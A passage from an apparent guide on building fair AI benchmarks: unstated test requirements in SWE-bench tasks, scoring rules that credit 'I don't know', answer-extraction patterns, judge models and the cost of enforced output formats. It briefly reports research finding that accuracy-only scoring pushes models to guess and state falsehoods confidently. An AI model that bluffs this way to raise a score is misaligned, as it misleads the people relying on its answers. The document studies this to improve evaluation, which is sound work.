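An example of the first fault comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The task described is to make a diagram feature use type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The unit tests import a function named `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the description. A model that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails at the import, before the tests can check its code's behavior.

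A task from sympy, a mathematics library, has the second fault. The developers' original change fixed three problems with one function, but the task description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that problem and then failed the unit tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected because its model had trouble with them, but it still amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16.4%. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure further progress.

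### What such a failure shows

The argument against blaming the model for these failures has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A failure counts against a model's ability only to the extent that an able model would have been less likely to fail.
2. If the checker enforces a requirement that the model can neither read nor infer, an able model will usually fail too.
3. Such a failure is therefore almost no evidence that the model lacks the ability.

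Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. A failure multiplies the odds that the model lacks the ability by

P(failure, if it lacks the ability) / P(failure, if it has the ability)

Suppose a model without the ability always fails. If an able model fails a fair task 10% of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that a model lacks the ability by 1 / 0.1 = 10. If the unit tests instead require a function name that an able model would choose only once in 20 attempts, an able model fails 95% of the time, and a failure multiplies the odds by only 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05.

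When tests check a requirement that the task description doesn't state, a pass may be more informative than a failure, because it may show that the solution was in the model's training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the unit tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Unstated requirements can therefore favour models that were trained on the solution.

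Keren and colleagues agree that real users are often ambiguous, and they build this into their benchmark, but they first write a clear version of each task. A separate agent then tries to solve the task with partial hints, which tests whether the simulated user has given enough information. After this test, they make the user vaguer and less cooperative, though the agent being tested can still ask the user questions.

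The objection holds for requirements that a model could infer, since an able model would then be likely to pass, but not for requirements that nobody could infer. In a later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, investigators studied nearby code and the project's conventions to decide which requirements could be inferred. If every other function in a file raises an error for negative numbers, the new function can fairly be expected to do the same, but no convention would lead a model to the name `get_annotation`.

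The third condition should therefore require that the instructions and the material available to the model together determine everything the checker enforces. A tester who wants to measure inference should be able to point to the evidence that would have let the model work out the requirement.

*TestJack* (2026) offers a more mechanical test, which classes a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt doesn't state it and most of the models that pass the task ignore it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, another coding benchmark, have underspecified prompts. The rule is easy to apply, but it would also class as ambiguous a requirement that experienced engineers would infer and most models miss.

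Sometimes the checker can avoid ambiguity in the prompt. In one DeepSWE task, the prompt allows two readings of how a log display should start when automatic scrolling is off. The official unit tests check the starting state only with scrolling on, where both readings give the same result.

### Attempts at repair

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task description to specify what the unit tests check. In principle, this is the right way to fix an unstated requirement.

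In practice it was not enough. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post from the day after the recommendation, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, with analysis by Claude. The requirements often included details of the developers' solution that no unit test checked. Many unit tests were also too lenient. One task asks for a way to register with an invitation but without an email address, yet both of its unit tests supply one.

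In another task, the unit test contradicts the instructions. The operator "is not one of" should return true for the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4], because 3 isn't in the list. But the test requires false, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

OpenAI's own audit of SWE-bench Pro also found many broken tasks. Researchers working with software agents judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The reviewers found overly strict unit tests, missing requirements, misleading prompts, and unit tests that covered too little of the requested change.

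Models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Broken tasks can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, and there is no simple way to correct for them.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes a revision based on two audits. In one, a model compared each task's instructions with its unit tests and reference solution. In the other, a judge model read failed attempts and decided whether the model being tested or the task was at fault. Together the audits flagged 200 tasks, and 642 of the original 731 remained after repairs and deletions.

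*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) uses a stricter method to audit SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for training models. When a model flags a unit test as possibly too strict, it must write a different fix and run the unit tests on it. The audit confirms the fault only if the tests reject that fix and models rate the fix as reasonable. Any tester would do well to write a second correct answer that looks unlike the first and see whether the checker accepts it.

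The same audit found that instructions are hard to repair, with only 184 of 588 attempts succeeding. Each repair had to state the missing requirement without revealing the solution, and the repaired task then had to pass the audit again.

### Instructions that state the scoring rule

Most tests also leave out the score for answering "I don't know". If only accuracy counts, that answer earns 0, the same as a wrong one, so a guess can only help. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They argue that optimizing for such benchmarks encourages models to state falsehoods with confidence.

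Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. The tester chooses a threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If p is the model's probability of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, at t = 0.75 it is 3, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly print 2 for t = 0.75.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain.

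The rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but the model still has to estimate the probability that its answer is correct. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about an equivalent rule, in which a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. An overconfident model will still answer too often.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). They used another equivalent rule, which awards t points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer. The models abstained more often as t rose, but at t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that abstained on every question would have.

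Stating the rule also changed which method looked best. The researchers tried a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under plain accuracy, the safeguard lowered every model's score because it removed some correct answers along with the wrong ones. With the rule stated, a version of the safeguard that never abstained when t was 0 raised every model's score at every penalty.

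Moon's later experiment shows how easily abstention can be misread. It tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, although a model that followed the rule should abstain more at 0.9.

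Without the extra line, abstention had plenty of room to rise, but the higher threshold lowered it by 5.5 points. With the line, abstention was already so high that it could barely rise. Some models also declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. The small models thus seem to have responded mainly to being offered the option to abstain. The four larger models in the earlier test did respond to the threshold, so this result may not apply to the strongest models.

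Even among larger models, an instruction that works for one may not work for another. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a prompt that made GPT-4o abstain below a stated confidence threshold. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases to find one that worked better. This is reasonable for studying how a model uses its confidence, but it would make a comparison of models unfair unless the researchers did the same for each model.

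A tester who wants to use a stated rule could write:

> A correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and "I don't know" scores 0. Answer only if you are more than 75% sure. Write "Answer: " followed by your answer or by "I don't know".

Abstentions are easier to check when the instructions name the reply to give. In Moon's experiment without the extra line, the judge counted 20.4% of replies as abstentions, but more than a third of these did not say they were abstaining in the first sentence. A program that checked only the first sentence would have missed them.

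Mentioning "I don't know" in the instruction can itself increase abstention, so the tester should also run a version that permits this reply but gives no points or threshold. *I-CALM* (2026) includes such a prompt as a baseline. The tester can then run the full instruction at t = 0.5 (penalty 1) and t = 0.9 (penalty 9) to see whether the threshold affects how often the model abstains. If it abstains equally often at both, its abstention rate is not evidence that it responded to the penalty.

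## Telling the model how to present its answer

A format instruction works only if the pattern that extracts the answer accepts every response that complies with the instruction. If the pattern finds no answer, most tests score the response 0, the same as a wrong answer.

### Instructions and their patterns

Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, tested whether long system prompts about a profession help a model answer science questions. The format instructions were in the user's message and stayed the same under all five system prompts, so they could not explain a difference between them. Each one asks for the answer on the last line of the response. A simple pattern can read each kind:

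- For an option letter, the last line should be "Answer: " and one of the listed letters, such as A to J. The pattern `^Answer: ([A-J])$` reads it.
- For a true-or-false question, the line should be "Answer: True" or "Answer: False". The pattern is `^Answer: (True|False)$`.
- For a number, Kassis asks for "plain digits with an optional sign, decimal point, or exponent" and no units. The pattern `^Answer: (-?\d+\.?\d*)$` reads most of these.

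In these patterns, `^` and `$` mark the start and end of a line, `\d` stands for a digit, and the parentheses enclose the part to keep. The third pattern matches 2.5 and -4 but not 3.2e-5, which Kassis gives as an example of an acceptable answer. A tester who used that pattern with that instruction would fail some models that followed the instruction.

### One response that parses and three that do not

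Suppose two families share 5 kg of rice equally, and the question is how many kilograms each family gets. In one version, the model chooses from A (2), B (2.5), C (3) and D (10). In the other, it gives a number. The strict patterns are the ones above. The loose patterns leave out the final `$`, so they allow any text after the required part.

| Last line of the response | Loose pattern finds | Strict pattern finds |
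|---|---|---|
| `Answer: B` | B | B |
| `Answer: **B**` | nothing | nothing |
| `Answer: 2,5` | 2 | nothing |
| `Answer: A or B` | A | nothing |

The second response is correct. Double asterisks produce bold text in a chat window, and many models add them by default. The program can safely delete asterisks here before it applies the pattern, because they don't change the answer.

The third response is also correct in countries that write decimals with a comma. The loose pattern stops at the comma and records 2, which looks like an ordinary wrong answer in the results. The strict pattern finds nothing, so the program can flag the response for someone to read.

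The last response should fail because it doesn't commit to an answer. A loose pattern would reject it only by luck, since the same pattern would accept "B or A" and match "Answer: Don't know" as option D. If a model writes "Answer: A" and then corrects it to "Answer: B" on the last line, the program should use the last match and accept B, because the instruction was to put the answer there.

### How often extraction fails

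Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured this for 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. They asked each model to end its response with "Final answer: " followed by its answer. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of responses in which the program found no answer. MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, and the other three are mathematics tests, arranged from easiest on the left to hardest on the right.

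| Model | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6 | 25.2 | 1.2 | 18.5 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9 | 7.4 | 25.4 | 92.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 34.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.1 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 33.3 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1.6 | 51.1 | 1.3 | 15.8 | 80.0 |

Larger models usually did better, but Llama-3 70B failed on MATH five times as often as the 8B version. The 70B model followed the same kind of instruction almost perfectly on MMLU, so it probably has a fixed way of ending a mathematical solution that the pattern didn't cover.

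The high rates on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, probably have another cause, the limit on response length. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues limited responses to 2,048 tokens, the small pieces of text that models produce, and a long solution can reach that limit before its last line. Qwen-3 32B almost always followed the format on GSM8K, so poor instruction-following is unlikely to be the reason it missed the format on half of the AIME questions. The tester has to raise the token limit, because a better pattern would not help with a response that stops halfway.

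These are small and medium-sized open models. The strongest current models follow simple formats more reliably, but a linguistics contest in 2026 showed that they still make enough formatting errors to change results.

### What it does to scores and rankings

A program can also extract a correct answer and still mark it wrong. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used the pattern `Final answer:\s*(.+)`, which keeps everything after the marker on that line. If the key is "C" and a model writes "Final answer: C) Paris", the program extracts "C) Paris" and marks it wrong because it doesn't match the key.

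To separate the two kinds of loss, they compared the program's scores with the verdicts of a large judge model, which had agreed with people on 97.5% of 3,212 labels. Llama-3 70B lost 30.4 points on the mathematics benchmarks, 29.0 of them through failed extraction. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on the multiple-choice benchmarks, but only 0.5 through failed extraction, so a tester who only counted unreadable responses would have missed almost all of this loss. Llama-3 70B fell by about 13 places among the 36 models, and Qwen-3 32B by almost 18.

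*EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a technical report on a European language model, describes a smaller comparison in which a person checked the answers. Three models each answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks. On MMLU, the pattern gave Gemma-3-27B 80% and Qwen-3-32B 79%, while the person gave them 80% and 85%. A five-point lead on 100 questions is weak evidence that Qwen is the better model, but sampling doesn't explain the change in order, because both methods scored the same responses. The effect was larger on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, where the pattern gave both models 59% and the person gave Gemma 59% and Qwen 73%. The report attributes such differences to bold, italic and boxed text, and to Gemma following the requested format more strictly.

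Number formats can make a model look weak in a whole language. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, studied MGSM, a set of 250 GSM8K questions with translations into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, but the lower score may not reflect weaker reasoning, because the widely used grading program for this benchmark can misread correct answers. The program deletes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point, so it records "2.000" (two thousand) as 2 and "18,00" (eighteen) as 1800.

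Applying a better extraction rule to the same responses raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0% to 90.0%. Correcting badly translated questions as well raised it to 98.4%. DeepSeek V3 scored 91.2% in French under both rules, so the old rule gave it a lead of 11.2 points over GPT-5, and 10 of those points came from the way the two models write numbers.

The largest change was in Bengali, where Gemma 3 27B's score rose from 45.2% to 86.4% on the original questions. The model often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals, and the old program did not recognize ১৮ as 18.

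These errors broke the rule that instructions must state everything the checker enforces. The MGSM prompts asked for a whole number after "Answer:" or its translation but did not mention separators or numerals, so a model that wrote "2.000" in French had followed the instructions. The new rule deletes most commas and full stops, so it would turn "12,5" into 125. Peter and colleagues could accept this because every answer in MGSM is a whole number, and they warn against using the rule on other tasks without revising it.

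Stronger models from 2026 had similar trouble with lists of answers. In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models the problems of that year's International Linguistics Olympiad, in which contestants work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from examples. The grading program compared each list with the key line by line, so one missing line could cause all the later answers to be marked wrong. Many models also added item labels or bold text, or put the whole list on one line.

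The researchers then cleaned up the answers and scored them again. The score, from 0 to 100, combines exact matches with a measure of shared characters.

| Model | Before clean-up | After clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |

Clean-up moved Gemini ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. This mattered because the researchers used the cleaned scores to choose the two best of these models, and only those two went on to the Olympiad's human jury. A compliance rate is a poor guide to how many points a model has lost through format faults. Before clean-up, Claude, GPT and Gemini all matched the required line format equally often (92.9%), but Claude lost 14 points through the faults and GPT lost none.

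### Failing to format and failing to know

Scoring unreadable responses as 0 combines them with wrong answers. Counting the two separately gives a range for the accuracy. Let N be the number of responses, C the number that the program read and found correct, and U the number that it could not read. The accuracy is between C/N, if every unreadable response is wrong, and (C + U)/N, if they are all right.

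Suppose the program reads 60 correct answers and 20 wrong ones from 100 responses, and cannot read the other 20. The model's accuracy is then between 60% and 80%. For Llama-3 70B on MATH, the range would be 92.1 percentage points wide, so the pattern's score is almost useless for measuring the model's mathematical ability. The range is valid only if the program correctly reads the answers it extracts, which is another reason to avoid loose patterns.

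Leaving out the unreadable responses gives 60/80, or 75%, but this figure can be misleading. Models reach the output limit more often on hard questions, so the readable responses may come mostly from easy ones.

Someone still has to read a sample of the responses from which no answer could be extracted to find out why they failed. Clean-up should change only the form of an answer. Removing asterisks or an item label is fair, but choosing B when the model wrote "A or B" answers the question for it. Sánchez and colleagues found that simple rules repaired most formatting faults but could not fix empty answers. They developed their extraction script on an older set of linguistics problems. This is good practice because a tester who writes repairs while looking at the final scores may correct for one model's formatting habits and overlook another's.

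Extraction errors do less harm when they affect both sides of a comparison about equally. Kassis found two faults in the grading of a set of bioinformatics problems. Correcting them changed the difference between two system prompts from −9.4 to −10.0 percentage points and left the conclusion the same. Both prompts ran on the same model, which probably formatted its answers similarly under each. Different models often format their answers differently, as the results for Qwen and Gemma show.

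### When the format is the thing measured

Sometimes a formatting error is a real failure. If another program will read the output, "**B**" may break that program even though a person would understand the answer. A tester who wants to know whether a model can work in such a system should count the error, but report it as a failure to follow the format instructions.

Some benchmarks measure only whether a model follows instructions about how to present its answer. The best known is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues released in 2023. Its prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding a certain word or dividing the response into a given number of sections. Developers soon began training models on instructions of this kind. Pyatkin and colleagues therefore built IFBench (2025) from 58 new constraints, to test whether models could follow instructions unlike those they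 were trained on.

A good score on such a benchmark doesn't guarantee readable answers elsewhere. In *EuroLLM-22B*, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen-3-32B and Gemma-3-27B scored almost the same on IFEval (82.8, 81.9 and 80.7). On GSM8K, however, accuracy measured by the pattern was 35 points below the human figure for Llama, 31 for Qwen and only 11 for Gemma.

The same report used judge models to grade IFEval, on the grounds that the benchmark has no answer key. This is odd, because IFEval's developers chose instructions that a program can check.

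A tester who wants to measure how well a model follows format instructions should ask questions that the model can certainly answer. If a model is asked for the capital of France in lower-case letters after "Answer: " and writes "Answer: Paris", the answer is correct and the only error is the capital letter. With a difficult question, the model could fail either because it couldn't answer or because it didn't follow the format.

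### Replacing the pattern with a judge model

When a test measures knowledge, a judge model can avoid most of these problems because it can recognize answers such as "**B**", "2,5" and "C) Paris" without a rule for each.

*EuroLLM-22B* compared the judges' and the pattern's verdicts with a person's. The judges' verdicts had a correlation of at least 0.96 with the person's for every model and benchmark, but the pattern's correlation ranged from 0.34 to 1. On GSM8K, the judges' accuracy figures were within half a point of the person's, while the pattern's were 11 to 35 points too low.

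But the pattern was perfect for Gemma on three of the four benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, one of the three, Gemma scored 59% when graded by either the person or the pattern, but 61% when graded by the judges. If a model follows the format, using a judge adds cost and a small chance of error.

The choice of judge also matters. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested several judges on MMLU responses. Qwen-3 14B matched the reference verdicts 98.6% of the time, compared with 88.1% for the pattern. JudgeLM 33B, a larger model trained specifically for judging, matched them only 66.6% of the time. JudgeLM normally gives a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted anything above 5 as correct, so part of its poor result may come from converting a quality score into a verdict of right or wrong.

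A judge model's verdicts also depend on its prompt, because the prompt defines what counts as correct. *BERT-as-a-Judge* instructs its judge to consider only the final answer and disregard the reasoning, while *EuroLLM-22B* has its judge decide whether the whole generated answer has the same meaning as the key. If a model reasons its way to the correct answer, B, but then writes "Answer: A" by mistake, the first prompt clearly requires a fail, while the second could allow a pass.

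There is less evidence on how much this changes scores. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that a judge prompt that allowed reasoning before the verdict did not improve accuracy over one that asked for the verdict alone. This is mildly reassuring, but both prompts defined a correct answer in the same words. *The Coin Flip Judge?* tested wording changes more directly, but on only 10 questions.

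Testers can measure how much prompt wording affects their own judge by running it with two or three equivalent prompts on 200 responses that people have already graded, then counting the verdicts that change. If 6 of the 200 change, wording alone could move a score by up to 3 points, so a 2-point difference between models is too small for the judge to establish which is better.

Even a good judge cannot reliably grade an unclear response. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues examined the 80 cases in which their reference judge and a person disagreed. In about a third, the response was ambiguous enough to support either verdict, for example because it gave more than one answer. Test instructions can address that problem by asking for exactly one answer.

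The judge's verdict also needs a format. Both prompts require the word "True" or "False" after a fixed marker, so a program still has to extract the verdict. This is easier because there is only one model and two possible answers, but the tester should count unreadable verdicts as well.

### Strict extraction first, then a judge

Extracting answers with a pattern first, and sending a judge only the responses the pattern can't parse, reduces the judge's work. If the pattern works on 80% of the responses, the judge handles only the other 20%.

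Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tried this with a small judge trained on about a million of the reference judge's verdicts. On multiple-choice questions, the pattern alone agreed with the reference 88.8% of the time. Adding the judge raised this to only 90.5%, while the judge alone reached 97.7%. The last figure is somewhat inflated because the small judge was trained on verdicts from the same model used as the reference, but the combination still recovered only a small part of the loss.

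The loose pattern probably explains the disappointing result. It accepted anything after "Final answer: ", so a response such as "C) Paris" counted as extracted, failed the comparison and never reached the judge. A strict pattern would have accepted only a single letter, so "C) Paris" would have gone to the judge. Sending more responses to the judge costs more, but the additional responses are the ones that the program cannot grade.

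If the pattern finds a single option letter that differs from the key, the answer is wrong and no judge is needed. A name or phrase that differs from the key may be a paraphrase, so the judge should see every such mismatch.

A clear instruction reduces the number of responses that need a judge. For multiple choice, a tester could write:

> Reason first if you need to. Then end with one line that contains only "Answer: " and one letter from A to D, without bold text or brackets.

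And for a number:

> End with one line that contains only "Answer: " and one number written in the digits 0 to 9. Use a full stop for decimals and no thousands separators or units, for example "Answer: 1234.5".

Telling the model to reason first matters because requiring only the answer can lower accuracy. The sample answers used to test the program should include bold text, a decimal comma, two candidate answers, a corrected answer and an empty reply.

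The results should show how the checker reached its verdicts, for example: "Of 1,000 responses, the pattern matched 930 and the judge decided 50. Another 12 gave no single answer, and 8 reached the length limit." If one model reaches the length limit much more often than another, the tester should raise the limit and rerun the test before comparing them.

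## When a required format lowers performance

A model can follow a format instruction perfectly and still lose points, because the format can change the answer it reaches. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, measure this loss as

format tax = accuracy with free-form answers − accuracy with a required format

JSON is a text format with labelled fields, such as `{"answer": 7}`, that programs can read easily. If a model gets 80% of the questions right in ordinary prose and 74% in JSON, the tax of requiring JSON is 6 percentage points. A negative tax means that the format helped.

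The drop in performance has two possible causes. One is the request itself, since asking for JSON may change how the model reasons. The other is constrained decoding, in which the software that runs the model blocks every token that would break the format. Many providers offer constrained decoding as an option, but a tester can also ask for a format without using it.

### How blocking works

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and scales up the rest:

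new probability of an allowed token = old probability / total old probability of all allowed tokens

Suppose a model has worked through the popsicle question and written `{"answer": `, and the format requires a whole number. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "$", 0.3 to "7" and 0.1 to "9", which is the wrong answer. The software blocks the dollar sign, so the probability of "7" rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and that of "9" to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The output will be valid JSON, but it will be wrong one time in four. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that blocking guarantees the form of a finished output but not its correctness.

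Blocking made the correct answer more likely here. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that blocking can never make the correct answer less likely if two conditions hold: the format allows that answer, and the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. This is because the software divides the probability of the correct token by a number no greater than 1 at every step. A format that accepts only whole numbers breaks the first condition when the answer is 2.5. If the model also has to write its reasoning inside the format, blocking can break the second condition by changing that reasoning, for better or worse.

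Blocking also checks only the next token. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which the string 00000 gets a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/17. Those figures fit a format that accepts 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings of zeros and ones that start with 1, and a model that assigns equal probability to all 32 five-digit strings of zeros and ones. The model starts with 0 half the time, and then blocking allows only 00000. Each of the other 16 accepted strings keeps its original probability of 1/32, so the proof holds, but all the probability that blocking frees goes to 00000.

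### Request or blocking

Lee and colleagues tested ten models, six of them open-weight (3 to 32 billion parameters) and four available only through their developers' services. They asked for responses in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. The reasoning benchmarks were MATH-500 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles). On these benchmarks, each format had only two fields, reasoning and then the answer. In the main comparison, the models ran without "thinking", a separate reasoning phase before the visible response.

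The 144 comparisons with free-form answers covered six open models, three benchmarks and four formats, each with and without blocking. The difference was statistically significant in 76 comparisons, and 72 of those were losses. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results. Qwen3-8B lost an average of 6.6 points without blocking and 8.7 with it, while OLMo 3.1 32B lost only 0.9 and 2.3. No format was consistently the worst.

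To separate the causes, the researchers ran identical prompts with and without blocking. Of 72 combinations of model, benchmark and format, 39 showed a significant effect, and in 36 of these the prompt alone was enough to produce it. Requesting the format lowered performance by 3.9 points on average, and blocking lowered it by another 1.6. Across all their prompts, blocking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% for free-form answers.

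Extraction errors could produce a similar pattern, because answers are harder to find among markup. Lee and colleagues therefore gave credit for a correct answer even if the format around it was broken. For multiple-choice questions, a pattern search was reliable enough. On MATH-500, however, the grading program rejected answers such as "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when the key was "3,5,7", and it did so more often in some formats than in others. Replacing the program with a judge model cut the average loss on that benchmark from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent loss came from grading errors.

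The fourth benchmark, WritingBench, has no answer key, so a judge model scored the quality of the writing. The judge might give lower scores just because the text contained LaTeX commands, so the researchers also had it score the text with the commands removed. Compared with its free-form writing, Qwen3-8B's LaTeX writing scored 13.7 points lower with the commands and 10.1 points lower without them, so most of the loss was in the writing itself.

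Other researchers dispute that blocking lowers performance so little. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Janghoon Lee, 2026) points out that a format also determines where the response stops, so the 1.6 points combine two effects that could cancel each other out. In one test of a very small model, stopping the response after one line lowered performance by 20.0 points, and blocking recovered 19.5 of them. Verma (2026) attributes the loss to the decoder in a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models* called "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request".

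In Lee and colleagues' own results, blocking lowered average scores only slightly for most models but very sharply for one. With blocking, GPT-5.4 nano's score on MATH-500 fell by 59.4 points when it answered in XML but did not fall when it answered in JSON. In XML, it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suggest that its developers trained it to produce JSON under blocking but not other formats.

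Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, found that blocking helps, sometimes by a lot. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K in JSON from 56.7% to 90.9%. But they marked unreadable responses as wrong, and only 62.6% of the responses without blocking were readable. About 91% of those readable responses were correct (56.7/62.6), almost the same as with blocking. So blocking fixed the format without much changing the quality of the mathematics, which is compatible with what Lee and colleagues found.

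### Answering first and formatting second

If performance drops because the model has to reason and format at the same time, separating the two should help. In two-step answering, the model first answers the question with no mention of a format. A second prompt then tells it to give the finished answer in the required format. Compared with one-step answering, this significantly raised accuracy in 42 of Lee and colleagues' 72 comparisons and lowered it in two. On ZebraLogic, Qwen3-8B went from 11 points below its free-form accuracy to 1 point above it.

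A format request probably lowers performance by shortening the reasoning. In about 110,000 pairs of responses, the formatted one was shorter 71% of the time, with a median difference of 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones least often when the length stayed the same, and more than 40% of the time where it changed most. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the two-step remedy, in which the model finishes reasoning before it formats the answer, so the format can't shorten the reasoning. Turning on thinking also helped, improving performance in 43 comparisons and lowering it in 11.

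Some of the two-step results look too good. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on GPQA was 7 points above its free-form accuracy, although reformatting an answer should not improve it. The second step may have supplied a letter where the first response gave none, or solved the question again. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, saw the opposite problem with LLaMA 3 8B, where the second step occasionally introduced errors. A tester should therefore ask only for a copy:

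> Copy the final answer from the response below into {"answer": "..."}. Do not solve the question or correct the response. If it gives no single final answer, write "none".

If the software blocks tokens in this step, the format has to allow "none". Nguyen and colleagues tested a tighter format on a task that required joining the last letters of four names. In one response, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". A format that required exactly four letters changed this to "oyaa", the correct answer. This restriction raised Llama3-8B's accuracy from 53.6% to 71.0%. It would be useful in a product, but in a test it corrects the model's mistake, so the score no longer reflects the model alone.

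Two-step answering needs a second call and roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method that needs only one call and fewer tokens. The model reasons freely until it produces a certain token, and then the decoder starts blocking tokens that would break the required format. This requires control over the decoder, which most commercial services don't give.

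*Beyond the greenwash* (2026), a study of models' environmental decisions, initially got unreadable responses about 95% of the time from two reasoning models, because the models ran out of tokens before choosing an option. The researchers then used the two-step method, letting the models finish reasoning and extracting the choice in a separate call, and 96% to 100% of the answers were usable.

### The order of the fields

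A one-step format is much safer if it asks for the reasoning before the answer. This prompt has them the wrong way round:

> A tank contains 240 litres of water. A pump removes 15 litres a minute for 6 minutes, and then someone adds 20 litres. How many litres are in the tank? Reply as {"answer": <number>, "reasoning": <text>}.

A model writes from left to right, so it has to give the number before it has written any working. It might reply `{"answer": 150, "reasoning": "The pump removes 90 litres, leaving 150. Adding 20 gives 170."}`. The reasoning reaches the correct answer, but the checker reads 150. The repair is to swap the fields:

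> Reply as {"reasoning": <text>, "answer": <number>}. Work through the problem in "reasoning" before you fill in "answer".

The tester should also read a few raw responses, because an option that guarantees valid JSON may not guarantee the order of the fields. When Tam and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo join the last letters of names in JSON mode, every response put the answer before the reasoning. They concluded that strict formats harm reasoning, although JSON mode matched or beat free text on some classification tasks, where the model only had to choose a label.

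The best-known rebuttal, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, came from a company that makes software for constrained decoding. Kurt showed that one of the JSON prompts included the words "must use the tool" but didn't describe a tool, mention JSON or name the fields. With better prompts, Llama-3-8B did slightly better with constrained decoding than without it on all three reasoning tasks: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on tracking objects through a series of swaps.

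Kurt was right about the prompts, but this comparison could not rule out that requiring a format lowers performance. Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, noticed that the "unstructured" prompts for the first two tasks also asked for JSON. The comparison on those tasks therefore measured the effect of blocking but not the effect of the request, which Lee and colleagues later found to be larger. Castillo asked for plain text in the unstructured version instead. Llama-3-8B still did about equally well both ways, but GPT-4o-mini scored 95.1% on the swaps task in plain text and 89.8% with enforced JSON.

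### Room to reason

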